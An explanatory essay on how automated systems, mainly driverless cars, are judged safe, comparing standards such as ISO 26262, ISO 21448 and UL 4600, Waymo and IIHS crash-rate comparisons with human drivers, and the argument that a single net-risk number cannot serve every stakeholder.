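# Defining the safety of automated systems: one metric or many constraints

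## What it means to call an automated system safe

An automated system is a machine whose computer makes decisions that a person used to make. One example is a driverless car, in which a computer does all the driving and no human driver is responsible for the trip. There are others in aircraft and medical software. Before such a system goes into service, somebody has to decide whether it is safe enough, and people disagree about how to decide. Some compare a single number, such as deaths or injuries per mile, with the same number for human drivers. Others want the system to meet several separate requirements, so that a good result on one cannot make up for a bad result on another. The dispute is most developed for driverless cars, where Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and William Widen, a legal scholar at the University of Miami, argued for separate requirements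 in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024).

In everyday English, safe means out of danger. Engineers call a system safe when the remaining risk is low enough to tolerate. In *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving*, Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025) call the first sense absolute and the second relative, and explain why only the relative sense can apply to a car. Developers cannot foresee every situation on a public road, and a car cautious enough to make up for that would be of little use for transport. Some risk therefore remains, and people can disagree about how much to accept and on whose behalf.

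### Harm, hazard and risk

A hazard is a potential source of harm. Nolte and colleagues use the example of a pedestrian to show how a hazard leads to harm. A collision is possible wherever cars and people share a street, but the hazard stays latent until a car behaves wrongly (for example, by failing to slow down) while a pedestrian is nearby. Engineers call that combination a hazardous event. It causes harm unless someone or something brings it under control in time. The probability of harm thus depends on how often the bad behaviour occurs, how much time the car spends near pedestrians, and how likely it is that someone can still avert the collision. Most technical standards define risk as this probability combined with the severity of the harm.

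Definitions of harm vary in breadth. *Managing Inherent Risk* (Braun, Brettin and colleagues, 2026) compares those in several standards. ISO/IEC Guide 51, a guide for people who write safety standards, defines harm broadly, including damage to property and the environment as well as injury. Nolte and colleagues would also include violations of what stakeholders value, such as mobility or obedience to the law. A stakeholder is anyone the system can harm or who is responsible for it, such as riders, pedestrians, fire crews, regulators and makers.

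A metric is a measured quantity, such as pedestrian injuries per million miles. A threshold is the value of a metric that separates acceptable from unacceptable. Different stakeholders may want different thresholds. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) bases the argument that an automated vehicle is safe on meeting risk thresholds that depend on the stakeholder. Some of these thresholds apply to the vehicle's operation as a whole and others to particular scenarios.

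### ISO 26262: the absence of unreasonable risk

The International Organization for Standardization, ISO, publishes the standard on which most automotive safety work builds, ISO 26262. The current edition dates from 2018; ISO (2018) has had it marked for revision since July 2024. It covers hazards that arise when a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems malfunction. Koopman and Widen lay out its definitions as a chain, in which each term rests on the next. In shortened form:

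- Safety is the absence of unreasonable risk.
- Unreasonable risk is any risk that people would find unacceptable in the given context, going by "valid societal moral concepts".
- Risk is the probability of harm combined with its severity.
- Harm is physical injury to people or damage to their health.
- A hazard is a potential source of harm that comes from malfunctioning behaviour.

Most of this is ordinary engineering, but the second link is a moral judgement, and the definition does not specify a numerical threshold or who decides. Braun and colleagues describe a "translation gap" between what a society finds morally tolerable and a criterion an engineer can apply. The criterion may be unclear or incomplete, or it may not fit the kind of risk the engineers have estimated. Meeting the criterion also does not guarantee public acceptance, because people respond to more than the calculated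 risk.

In practice, engineers rate each hazardous event separately for the severity of the possible injury, exposure (how often the car is in situations where the event could happen) and controllability (how easily people could still avoid the harm). They use these ratings to assign the event a level from A to D, with D carrying the strictest development requirements. Koopman and Widen report that the industry tends to deem a system safe once no single hazard still poses an unreasonable risk. ISO 26262 does not explicitly require engineers to add up the risks from all the hazards or to consider dangers that arise when everything works as designed.

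### ISO 21448: working as designed, but not well enough

A car can injure someone even when all its parts are working. ISO 21448, a companion standard on the "safety of the intended functionality" (ISO, 2022), addresses this. It keeps the older definitions of risk and unreasonable risk but replaces "malfunctioning" with "hazardous" in the definition of a hazard, so a hazard no longer has to result from a fault.

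The standard attributes such hazards to two kinds of shortcoming. The specification may have a gap, such as an uncommon road sign that nobody included and the system therefore cannot handle. Or the technology may not be capable enough, as in ISO's example of an automatic emergency brake that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes hard on a highway. The system's perception is not accurate enough for that scene, even though no component has failed. Either shortcoming causes a hazard only when a particular circumstance, called the triggering condition, activates it. ISO considers these problems especially relevant to systems that use machine learning, whose designers do not write out each rule by hand.

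Developers following ISO 21448 also state an acceptance criterion, which sets a threshold. One example in the standard is a tolerable rate of one accident per X kilometres, based on traffic statistics. Developers then set a validation target, such as a test run of Y hours without hazardous behaviour, which they can use to argue that the car meets the criterion. X and Y are placeholders in the standard itself, which leaves its users to choose the numbers.

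This method depends on developers finding enough of the dangerous situations before release, which Koopman and Widen doubt is possible. If the remaining hazards are very numerous and each is very rare, a long test programme will reveal only a few of them, and the rest will appear once the cars are in service. ISO 21448 provides for monitoring and correction after release, but it still presumes that the risk is reasonable at release.

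### UL 4600: loss, and a case for safety

UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), known as UL 4600, is a standard for vehicles that operate without human supervision. As Koopman and Widen summarise it, UL 4600 defines risk in terms of "loss", whereas the ISO standards use harm. A loss is any substantive adverse outcome, from damage to property or the environment to the injury or death of animals or people.

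UL 4600 centres on the safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. For a driverless car, the environment is its operating domain, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions its makers designed it for. If a company limited its cars to one city and kept them off the road in snow, its safety case would cover only snow-free driving in that city.

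UL 4600 defines a risk as acceptable if it is low enough to achieve the overall risk set out in the safety case, and a system as safe if its remaining risk is acceptable. The maker, who usually writes the safety case, therefore has considerable latitude. One maker could argue only that its cars kill fewer people than human drivers do, while another could set a separate limit for pedestrians. UL 4600 narrows this latitude with long lists of matters to consider, and it strongly recommends adding up the risk of the whole system, but it does not set a limit for the total.

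*Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) makes the absence of unreasonable risk the top claim of the safety case for Waymo's driverless cars. It divides hazards into three groups: those from the vehicle's architecture, such as a blind spot between sensors; those from its driving, such as passing too close to a cyclist; and those from running the service, such as badly secured cargo. Each group has its own acceptance criteria. The paper acknowledges a standing worry that a company will fill its safety case with favourable evidence and leave out the rest, and gives this as one reason for publishing Waymo's method.

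### What the human driver used to do

These definitions were developed for cars with drivers, who did more for safety than steer and brake. The standards' term for the moment-to-moment work of driving is the dynamic driving task: controlling direction and speed, watching the surroundings, responding to what happens there, planning manoeuvres and signalling to others. ISO 21448 uses a scale from 0 to 5 to show what the person and the system each do. At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road. At Level 3, the system also watches the road, but a person must be ready to take over when it reaches its limits. From Level 4 on, the system must deal with its own failures, for example by pulling over and stopping. Level 4 cars drive themselves only within a limited operating domain, a restriction that Level 5 would remove. Driverless cars are Level 4 or 5, and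 Waymo's are Level 4.

The change raises a problem for the controllability rating in ISO 26262. Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026), in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that the rating presupposes an attentive driver, and they quote the definition as if it mentioned only the driver's reactions. The wording in ISO (2018) is broader and covers "the persons involved", who can include passengers and people near the vehicle. Their argument still holds, because a passenger in the back seat cannot brake and a pedestrian can at best jump clear. They propose also measuring how reliably the car can hand control to a backup system in time and how well other road users can anticipate what the car will do.

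Koopman and Widen list four further duties that pass from the driver to the machine:

- coping with objects and events that nobody anticipated
- recognising when conditions have gone beyond the operating domain, as in a sudden downpour, and responding sensibly
- fitting in with other people's activities on the road, including those of fire crews and road workers
- obeying the law and ethical limits, even where a breach might look harmless

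Remote staff can help with some of this, though a large fleet cannot lean on them for much of it.

San Francisco's experience shows how easily the third duty can fall outside the definitions. Emergency services there reported at least 55 incidents in which driverless taxis interfered with their work, and the fire department later put the figure at 74. Often the car had not hit anything but was in the way because it had stopped where it was, as designed, when it met a situation it could not handle. Koopman and Widen note that nobody definitively showed that any of these incidents harmed a person. Even so, delaying an ambulance or a fire engine can put people at risk. A car that stops as designed has not malfunctioned, so the hazard falls outside ISO 26262. ISO 21448 could in principle treat the stop as a gap in the specification, but Koopman and Widen read that standard as emphasizing crashes.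 They concluded that the definitions themselves needed rewriting.

### Three rules for reaching a verdict

There are several ways to turn a car's measurements into a decision about its safety. One way is to compare a single metric with a threshold. The usual choice is net risk, the total expected harm to everyone the system affects, with human drivers as the standard of comparison (a requirement known as positive risk balance). Another way is to compute a weighted score by multiplying each measurement by a weight that reflects its importance and adding the results, so that a gain on one can offset a loss on another. The pass-all rule treats each requirement as a safety constraint that the system must meet however well it does elsewhere, so a system that misses one is unacceptable.

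The rules can differ widely. Suppose a city is considering two driverless cars, A and B, and knows how each would compare with human drivers on the same streets.

| Per billion miles | Human drivers | Car A | Car B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupant deaths | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Pedestrian deaths | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Blocked ambulances | 10 | 60 | 20 |
| All deaths | 12 | 8 | 9 |
| Weighted score (death = 1, blocked ambulance = 0.05) | 12.5 | 11 | 10 |

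Measured by total deaths, both cars are safer than human drivers, and A is the safer of the two. The blocked ambulances don't affect this result because the metric doesn't include them.

B has the better weighted score when the weight is 0.05, because twenty blocked ambulances then count as much as one death, and A blocks forty more of them than B. The ranking depends on the weight, and the accident data can't show which weight is right. For a weight *w*, A scores 8 + 60*w* and B scores 9 + 20*w*, so the two are equal when *w* is 0.025, or forty blocked ambulances to a death. Below that weight, A scores better than B. Above 0.08, A does worse than the human drivers, whose score is 12 + 10*w*.

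Suppose the city applies the pass-all rule and requires each car to be no worse than human drivers on each of the first three rows. Neither car passes, because A kills more pedestrians and blocks more ambulances than human drivers do, and B blocks more ambulances. If the fire department could accept 25 blocked ambulances per billion miles, B would pass and A would still fail, so the choice of thresholds matters here as much as the choice of weights did before. The rule also creates a sharp cutoff. With the limit at 10, a car that blocked 11 ambulances would fail however few people it killed. Rejecting both cars would also lead to more deaths than approving B, since the table implies 12 deaths per billion miles with human drivers and 9 with B.

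## Safety as one number: harm per mile compared with human drivers

The simplest way to judge a driverless car is to ask whether it causes less harm per mile than human drivers do in comparable conditions. In 2017 a German government commission on the ethics of automated driving made this a condition for licensing. Automated systems had to be expected to produce "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving", which the commission called a positive balance of risks. According to *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024), the German car industry has treated positive risk balance as its guide to acceptable safety ever since.

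The case for this test is strong because a harm rate directly measures what most people want from a safe car, which is that it doesn't kill or injure anyone. Compliance with an engineering standard is at best indirect evidence of that. Rates per mile can be compared across companies, cities and years, and outsiders can check them if the company publishes its crashes and mileage. The test counts every injury the same, whoever suffers it, and judges a company on its overall record rather than on how advanced its sensors are or on one alarming video. A city that rejects a car that would halve road deaths has to justify the deaths it could have prevented.

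The test doesn't specify how much safer than a human driver a car should be. Koopman and Widen cite research by Liu and colleagues in which people found a car tolerable if it was four or five times as safe as a human driver, but broadly acceptable only if it was a hundred times as safe. Some researchers would deploy cars that are just 10 percent safer, because people would also die while waiting for better ones. Crash data can be used to check which of these thresholds a car has met, but not to decide which one to adopt.

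### Four counts and a ratio

The calculation needs only four counts: crashes and miles for the driverless cars, and crashes and miles for human drivers. Dividing crashes by miles gives a rate for each group, and dividing one rate by the other gives a ratio:

ratio = (driverless crashes ÷ driverless miles) ÷ (human crashes ÷ human miles)

A ratio of 0.2 means that the driverless cars crash 80 percent less often per mile than human drivers. Any ratio below 1 is a positive risk balance for the kind of crash being counted. Most of the work is making the four counts comparable.

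The two crash counts come from different records. In the United States, companies report driverless crashes to the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Until June 2025, they had to report any physical contact, even a scraped undercarriage. Data on human drivers' crashes come from police records, and NHTSA estimates that about 60 percent of crashes with only property damage and 32 percent of crashes with injuries are not reported to the police. Comparing the raw counts would make driverless cars look much worse than they are.

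One remedy is to compare only crashes serious enough to appear in both sets of records. Waymo's three main groups are crashes that injure anyone, crashes that set off an airbag, and crashes that seriously injure or kill someone. It classifies each crash by the worst injury to anybody involved, including pedestrians and people in other cars, so a crash that injures five people counts once. For the first group, Waymo also raises the human rate to allow for the 32 percent of injury crashes missing from police records. Waymo reports 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and without this correction the figure would be about 74 percent.

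The comparison also depends on whether analysts count crashes or crashed vehicles. Suppose two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then collide. There has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A driverless car that hits somebody else's car after 100 miles has done as well as those two drivers, but it will seem twice as bad if an analyst divides human crashes, instead of crashed vehicles, by human miles. This mistake is easy to make with national statistics. Waymo calculates that the US rate for 2022 was 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

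The last step is to match the human baseline to the places where the driverless cars operate. Waymo takes human crashes and mileage from the same counties, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. Dense districts have more crashes per mile, so this weighting usually raises the human rate. The method cannot adjust for time of day, because the mileage data for human drivers are annual averages.

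These steps produce a separate ratio for each level of severity. To combine them into one figure for net risk, somebody would have to decide how many broken arms count as much as one death. A maker can avoid that decision by requiring a positive risk balance at every injury level, so that a fall in minor injuries cannot offset a rise in deaths. The car would then have to meet several thresholds, each still a comparison with human drivers.

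### Estimating the number before release

Crash rates can be measured only after cars are on the road, so a maker who wants to show a positive risk balance before release has to predict it. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how BMW did this for its first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 kilometres per hour. The engineers list the scenarios in which the car could do something dangerous, collect data on how often each scenario arises and how often each component fails in it, and then run simulations to estimate the remaining risk.

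They illustrate the method with three sensors of different kinds: a camera, a radar and a lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The car brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of the three detect the person. In 1,000 test encounters, the sensors miss the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times respectively. A clean record over 1,000 trials does not prove that a sensor never fails, so the engineers add one to each count of misses and two to the number of trials. This gives failure probabilities of 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. If the sensors fail independently of one another, the probability that at least two miss the same pedestrian is

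p = p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 0.000011

or about 1 in 91,000. Had the engineers tested the car as a whole, they would have needed about 100,000 successful stops without a failure to support the same estimate. Knowing how the parts fit together reduces the testing by a factor of 100.

The saving depends on the assumption of independence. If heavy rain degrades the camera and the lidar at the same time, the car will fail more often than the formula predicts. Werling and colleagues assume independence for a first analysis, and their framework examines dependent performance later. A predicted risk balance still depends on such assumptions, which is one reason to check it against crashes once the cars are in service.

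### Waymo's figures through June 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The table shows the combined results for all five areas. The crash counts are calculated from the percentage reductions and the numbers of avoided crashes that Waymo publishes.

| Crash outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
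|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The bottom row has the largest reduction but the fewest events, only three, and chance could easily have produced one or seven. If the human rate is treated as exact, the standard method for rare counts, which Waymo also uses for its rates, gives a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 85 to 99 percent for the reduction in serious crashes. The same calculation gives 79 to 85 percent for crashes with any injury. Chance is therefore not a plausible explanation for either reduction. Waymo doesn't publish a comparison for deaths because even this mileage is too small to support one.

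Waymo also reports fewer crashes that injured people outside the car, with 7 injuring pedestrians, against 93 expected from human drivers, and 9 injuring cyclists, against 65 expected. Rear-end collisions improved least, with 88 injury crashes against 169 expected. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), an earlier journal paper from the company, covered 56.7 million miles and found the biggest reduction at intersections, where there were 96 percent fewer injury crashes, with an interval of 87 to 99 percent.

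### An independent check

Waymo chose the methods behind those figures, though it publishes the data needed to repeat them. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, made its own comparison with different methods. Its study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), started with 1,692 reports that companies had filed with NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. The researchers then excluded incidents that happened off public roads, with the automation switched off, or without a real crash, which left 736. They read the written accounts of these and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. They decided that 159 met or might have met this standard, and 64 of those involved a Waymo with no human driver.

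The 64 crashes happened over about 50 million miles, a rate of 1.28 per million miles. The rate for human drivers in the same areas was 4.06, so Waymo's was 68 percent lower, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 60 to 75 percent. In the same paper, Waymo's rate was 81 percent lower for crashes with injuries and 85 percent lower for single-vehicle crashes. All three figures are correct, but only the 68 percent figure covers crashes in general.

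The results varied by city and type of crash. Waymo's rate was 76 percent lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71 percent lower in Los Angeles and 35 percent lower in San Francisco. It was 3 percent higher in Austin, where Waymo had only two crashes. For crashes with cyclists, Waymo's rate was 19 percent higher than the human rate, but this estimate was based on three crashes, and the interval ran from 62 percent below the human rate to 3.7 times that rate.

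Waymo's own figure of 86 percent fewer cyclist injuries lies outside that interval. The two comparisons cover different periods and kinds of crash, and use different baselines. Teoh and colleagues took the human rate from each whole urban area, without giving extra weight to the districts where Waymo drives. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in their data were on roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8 percent of human crashes. Waymo's cars were evidently driving on a different mix of streets, probably one with more cyclists.

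The choice of baseline can greatly change the result, as San Francisco shows. Human drivers there have 1.27 injury crashes per million miles in the IIHS study but 6.71 in Waymo's data, more than five times as many. The correction for unreported crashes explains part of the gap, and most of the rest probably comes from Waymo's focus on the dense streets where it operates. With the same correction applied to the IIHS baseline, Waymo's current rate of 0.67 would be a reduction of about 64 percent instead of 90 percent. Waymo's baseline is likely the fairer one because it better matches the streets its cars use. On either baseline, the cars have fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers.

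Teoh and colleagues could calculate a rate only for Waymo. They found 41 crashes involving Cruise's driverless cars that were, or may have been, serious enough to report. Cruise, a rival that stopped driverless service in October 2023, had not released the mileage needed to calculate a rate, and federal rules do not require companies to report it. So anyone can audit the rate in principle, but in practice they need the company to release its mileage.

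### The New York comparison with professional drivers

Robotaxis mostly replace taxi and ride-hailing drivers, who may drive better or worse than the general public. In July 2026 a research programme at Hunter College led by Sam Schwartz, a former New York City traffic commissioner, compared Waymo with the city's for-hire drivers. Open Plans, an advocacy group that worked on the report, said in its announcement, *NEW STUDY*, that Waymo had about 67 percent fewer injury crashes per mile than for-hire vehicles but one and a half times their rate of crashes that killed or seriously injured someone.

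The second claim rested on very few events. Waymo had three such crashes in 220 million miles nationwide, or 0.014 per million miles, and the for-hire fleet had 16 in 1.75 billion miles in New York, or 0.009 per million miles. The magazine City Journal pointed out in a reply that the report's confidence intervals overlapped, running from 0.003 to 0.040 for Waymo and from 0.005 to 0.015 for the for-hire fleet. The data were compatible with Waymo being several times worse or several times better.

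City Journal also found that the report had defined serious injuries inconsistently. For vehicles in general, it had used a broad category that included concussions and fractures, but for taxis and ride-hailing cars it had used a city category that covers only injuries that threaten life or are likely to cause long-term disability. This affected the ratio of serious crashes to fatal ones, which was about 13 to 1 for all vehicles in the city and almost 1 to 1 for the for-hire fleet. If the for-hire fleet's crashes followed the citywide pattern, it would have had about 190 serious crashes instead of 16, and Waymo's rate would be about an eighth of the fleet's.

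The researchers withdrew the safety comparison, citing discrepancies in the city's data and definitions, according to an editor's note in *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?* (Nessen, 2026). Their revised version put Waymo 62 percent below the for-hire fleet for injury crashes and 87 percent below it for crashes causing serious injury or death (Nessen, 2026, *War over robotaxis in NYC heats up after retracted Waymo report*). The 87 percent figure is very close to City Journal's rough estimate.

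The episode supports the claim that a single number can be audited. Waymo and other critics could see where the figures came from, and the authors corrected them within weeks. It also shows that changing the definition of one of the four counts can reverse the conclusion. Even the revised comparison cannot establish how Waymo's cars would perform in New York, because it compares their driving in other cities with human driving in New York, where Waymo has carried no passengers without a driver.

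### Which human, in which car?

Professional drivers are one possible baseline. The average in the police data includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones, so a comparison with it estimates what would happen if driverless cars replaced driving as it is now. A comparison with sober, attentive drivers would test whether the car drives as well as a person can. Teoh and colleagues regard both as legitimate questions. Waymo has tested its system in simulation against a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the conflict develop, but it cannot calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody records how many miles people drive in that state. Streetsblog NYC's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) objects to the human standard altogether, arguing that matching human drivers would still leave the streets unlivable.

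Risk also depends on the type of road. Koopman and Widen note that in Pennsylvania the death rate per mile on the most dangerous class of road is about five times the rate on the safest. A driverless service that operated only on safer roads in fair weather could therefore have a lower death rate than the statewide average without driving any better than a person. The Waymo and IIHS comparisons reduce this problem by using local data and leaving out freeways, though Teoh and colleagues lacked the mileage data needed to adjust for lighting, wet roads or speed limits.

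Comparing an automated car with the average car can hide the computer's faults if the automated car has better safety equipment. Koopman and Widen call this a risk subsidy. Suppose the average car on the road has 10 crashes per million miles, and a new car with automatic emergency braking has 8 when a person drives it and 9 when its computer does. The computer-driven car crashes 10 percent less often than the average car but 12.5 percent more often than the same car driven by a person, so buyers would be safer still with the automation off.

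They support the idea with an analysis by Noah Goodall of cars that a human must supervise. *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, his 2023 paper, adjusted one manufacturer's quarterly crash rates for road type and driver age. By their account, after these adjustments, crashes among early users of an automation feature were an estimated 11 percent more frequent with the feature on than off, though the cars still did much better than the US fleet as a whole. An 11 percent difference from such sparse data is weak evidence that the automation caused harm, but it does show that equipment, roads and drivers can account for much of an apparent benefit. The finding concerns supervised systems, whose human supervisors may become inattentive.

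The evidence for driverless cars is better, and it suggests the opposite. Waymo cites research with the insurer Swiss Re on claims over 25 million miles. Waymo had 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars overall. Compared with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which have more modern safety equipment, the reductions were 86 and 90 percent. If newer equipment explained most of Waymo's advantage, the gap should have narrowed much more. The comparison is imperfect because those cars are not identical to Waymo's and their owners may differ from other drivers, but risk subsidy can account for only a small part of the result.

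### Software updates, blame and empty cars

A driverless fleet can receive new software overnight, whereas the human baseline changes slowly. Waymo's totals combine all the software versions it has used, because separating them would leave too few crashes for each version. More than four-fifths of its miles to June 2026 came after the period that Teoh and colleagues studied, so the totals mostly reflect recent software, while the IIHS result describes earlier versions. Neither figure can show that the next update will be as good. Koopman and Widen worry that a faulty update could cause a cluster of severe crashes before the company can withdraw it. This could happen even to a fleet with an excellent long-run average. Rather than rely on the average to catch such faults, Waymo tests each release against its own acceptance criteria before deploying it. It states that the crash comparison is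 not meant to establish whether the cars are "safe enough".

People also disagree about whether to count crashes that someone else caused. One of the three serious crashes in the New York dispute took place in San Francisco on 19 January 2025. *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?* (Miller, 2026) reports that a Tesla travelling at 98 miles per hour hit a line of cars at a red light, killing a person in one of them and pushing that car into an empty Waymo. Removing such crashes from Waymo's side alone would distort the ratio, even though it seems odd to hold them against the computer driver, because the police data on human drivers also include people who were hit while sitting at a red light. Waymo leaves these crashes in, and so do Teoh and colleagues.

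Counting only blameworthy crashes would also hide useful information. Among the two-vehicle crashes in the IIHS data, Waymo's cars rear-ended the other vehicle in 2, a rate 91 percent below that of human drivers. The other vehicle rear-ended the Waymo in 13, a rate 40 percent below the human one, though the uncertainty interval just includes no difference. The driver behind usually bears the legal blame, but a car that brakes unexpectedly can contribute to such crashes, and a regulator would want to know about a pattern of them.

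Waymo leaves out of its comparison any crash in which nothing touched its car, even if the car allegedly contributed, because police data do not list vehicles that escaped contact. This keeps the Waymo and human figures comparable. Under this rule, if a driverless car stops across a lane and two other drivers collide while swerving around it, the crash counts only if one of them also hits the stopped car.

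Finally, a driverless car can travel with nobody inside. Of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS study, 31 involved an empty car. Four-fifths of those damaged only property, compared with just over half of the crashes with passengers in the Waymo. Teoh and colleagues call this a statistical bias but accept that having fewer people at risk can also be a real benefit. Empty cars cannot explain the whole reduction in injury crashes, because airbag crashes fell by about as much and an airbag can go off in an empty car.

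Empty driving is a separate problem for measuring harm per mile. Open Plans reported that Waymo's cars drive 1.71 miles for every mile they carry a passenger, while New York's ride-hailing cars drive 1.49. If both had the same crash rate per vehicle mile, Waymo would have about 15 percent more crashes per passenger mile. This difference is small compared with the reductions in the current data. A fleet with 18 percent of the human injury rate would have to drive more than five miles for each human-driven mile it replaced before total injury crashes rose.

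### Harm and disruption outside the crash data

All of these figures concern crashes, but some of the most persistent complaints about driverless cars involve no crash. The best documented is interference with emergency crews. San Francisco's fire department counted 74 incidents in 2023, none with a confirmed injury. The count has no accompanying mileage or comparable figure for human drivers. If a late ambulance did make a patient's condition worse, the harm would appear in a hospital record, if anywhere, and no one would trace it to a parked robotaxi.

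Stopped school buses are another example. US drivers must stop when a school bus puts out its stop sign, because children may cross the road. By early December 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, had reported at least 19 illegal passes by Waymo vehicles since the start of the school year. Waymo said that nobody had been hurt, and it recalled the software that month. Human drivers pass stopped buses too, and judging whether Waymo's vehicles were worse would require knowing how often humans do it per mile. But the law forbids every such pass, whatever the driver's record.

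Many cars in a fleet can also fail at once. In August 2023 about ten Cruise cars stopped in the streets of San Francisco's North Beach, and the company blamed a mobile network overloaded by a music festival. On 20 December 2025 a power cut knocked out traffic lights across much of the city, Waymo cars stalled at intersections, and the company suspended its service. News accounts of both events mentioned no injuries. Koopman and Widen had warned of this kind of failure. Forecasts based on crash rates usually assume that cars fail independently, as human drivers mostly do, but a fleet that shares one computer driver and one network can block many streets in the same hour. If a fire broke out during that hour, the blocked streets could delay fire engines, a danger that the average number of crashes per mile would not reflect well.

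A count of past injuries also leaves out near misses that are signs of future harm. If an empty car drives into deep water and stalls, nobody is injured, and the airbags may not deploy. If they don't, the incident adds nothing to any row of Waymo's table, although the same mistake could drown passengers.

In a letter to all developers of driverless systems on 8 July 2026, the federal regulator treated one such pattern as a safety problem in its own right. NHTSA (2026) described cars that had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. It called a car that cannot deal safely with emergency crews "a danger to the general public" and classed the failing as a functional insufficiency, the term ISO 21448 uses for a system that works as designed but not well enough. The agency summoned developers to meetings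 by the end of the month to present their solutions and said it would use its enforcement powers against those who did not address significant safety concerns.

The letter names no company, counts no incidents and reports no injuries, so it is much weaker evidence about the size of the risk than the crash data. A defender of the single number could fairly ask how often human drivers block ambulances, and could also propose a broader number, since net risk in principle already includes the patient in the delayed ambulance. San Francisco's 74 reports do not provide any of the figures needed to calculate that number: how often driverless cars delay emergency crews per million miles, how long the delays last, how much harm each minute does, and the same figures for human drivers.

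## The argument that one number cannot serve every stakeholder

If net risk leaves out a delayed ambulance, one remedy is to add it to the total. Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, argues that no such addition would be enough. He would keep positive risk balance as a minimum requirement. But he thinks a car could exceed that minimum by a wide margin and still be unacceptable because of whom it harms, or how. He does not set out his reasoning formally, but it comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

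1. Stakeholders have different safety requirements.
2. Anyone who judges a car by a single number has to convert those requirements into a common unit.
3. After the conversion, a gain for some people can offset a loss for others.
4. Some of these offsets are unacceptable.
5. Therefore no single number can define acceptable safety.

The argument depends mainly on premise 4, a moral claim without which the conclusion fails. Premises 1 to 3 describe how people's interests differ and how addition works, and a defender of net risk can accept them with minor changes. Even if all four premises are true, they show only that an unacceptable car could pass a test based on a single number, not that one ever has.

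### Three imaginary fleets

In Koopman's main example, every car in the US becomes driverless overnight. Road deaths fall from about 40,000 a year to 10,000, but all 10,000 victims are children on marked crossings in school zones, and in every case the car was speeding and had just run a red light. Koopman stresses that he does not expect this to happen, but uses it to argue that the public would care more about the 10,000 children than about the 30,000 lives saved, and would have good reason to. For comparison, 7,522 pedestrians of all ages died on US roads in 2022.

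In another of his examples, affluent people ride in robotaxis that never kill their occupants, while the risk triples for pedestrians who cannot afford a ride. Pedestrian deaths would rise from 7,522 to 22,566, but total deaths would still fall by more than 17,000. In *Potential Crash Rate Benchmarks for Automated Vehicles*, Goodall (2021) describes a smaller case, in which an automated vehicle kills 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians. This saves 900 lives on balance, but Goodall thinks it still may not be acceptable. The philosopher Patrick Lin had the same worry about cyclists, according to *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020).

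A defender of the single number could respond by giving deaths in the losing group more weight. The table shows the break-even weight, above which the fleet would fail on a weighted score. It equals the number of deaths avoided divided by the number added.

| Example | Deaths avoided | Deaths added | Net change | Break-even weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children at school crossings | 40,000 | 10,000 | −30,000 | 4 |
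| Safe riders, tripled pedestrian risk | 32,478 | 15,044 | −17,434 | 2.2 |
| Goodall's occupants and pedestrians | 1,000 | 100 | −900 | 10 |

The figures for school crossings are calculated as if no children now die this way, and those for the robotaxis as if everyone except pedestrians becomes completely safe.

Koopman asks whether a pedestrian's death should count two or three times as much as an occupant's. In his robotaxi example, the fleet passes on the weighted score at a weight of two and fails at three. A larger weight means that more occupants must be saved to offset each pedestrian death, but it does not rule out such offsets. At a weight of 10, the weighted harms and benefits of Goodall's vehicle are equal, and it would pass if it saved one more occupant.

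People might object to the school-crossing example because the victims are children, because the cars break the law, and because the deaths share a cause that engineers could presumably fix. Koopman and Widen have a simpler example, in which pedestrian deaths fall by 90 percent but every remaining death happens because a car rolled through a stop sign. Nothing in the example makes any group worse off, so if this fleet still seems unacceptable, the reason must be the lawbreaking or the failure to fix it. The example supports a separate rule against negligent driving but not premise 4, because no one is made worse off for someone else's benefit.

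Koopman and Widen defend such a rule by pointing out that the law does not excuse a homicide because the killer once saved a thousand lives. That is a good reason to hold a company liable for each crash its cars cause through negligence, but it does not settle whether the cars should be on the road, because a court can assign blame for one death without asking how many people would have died otherwise.

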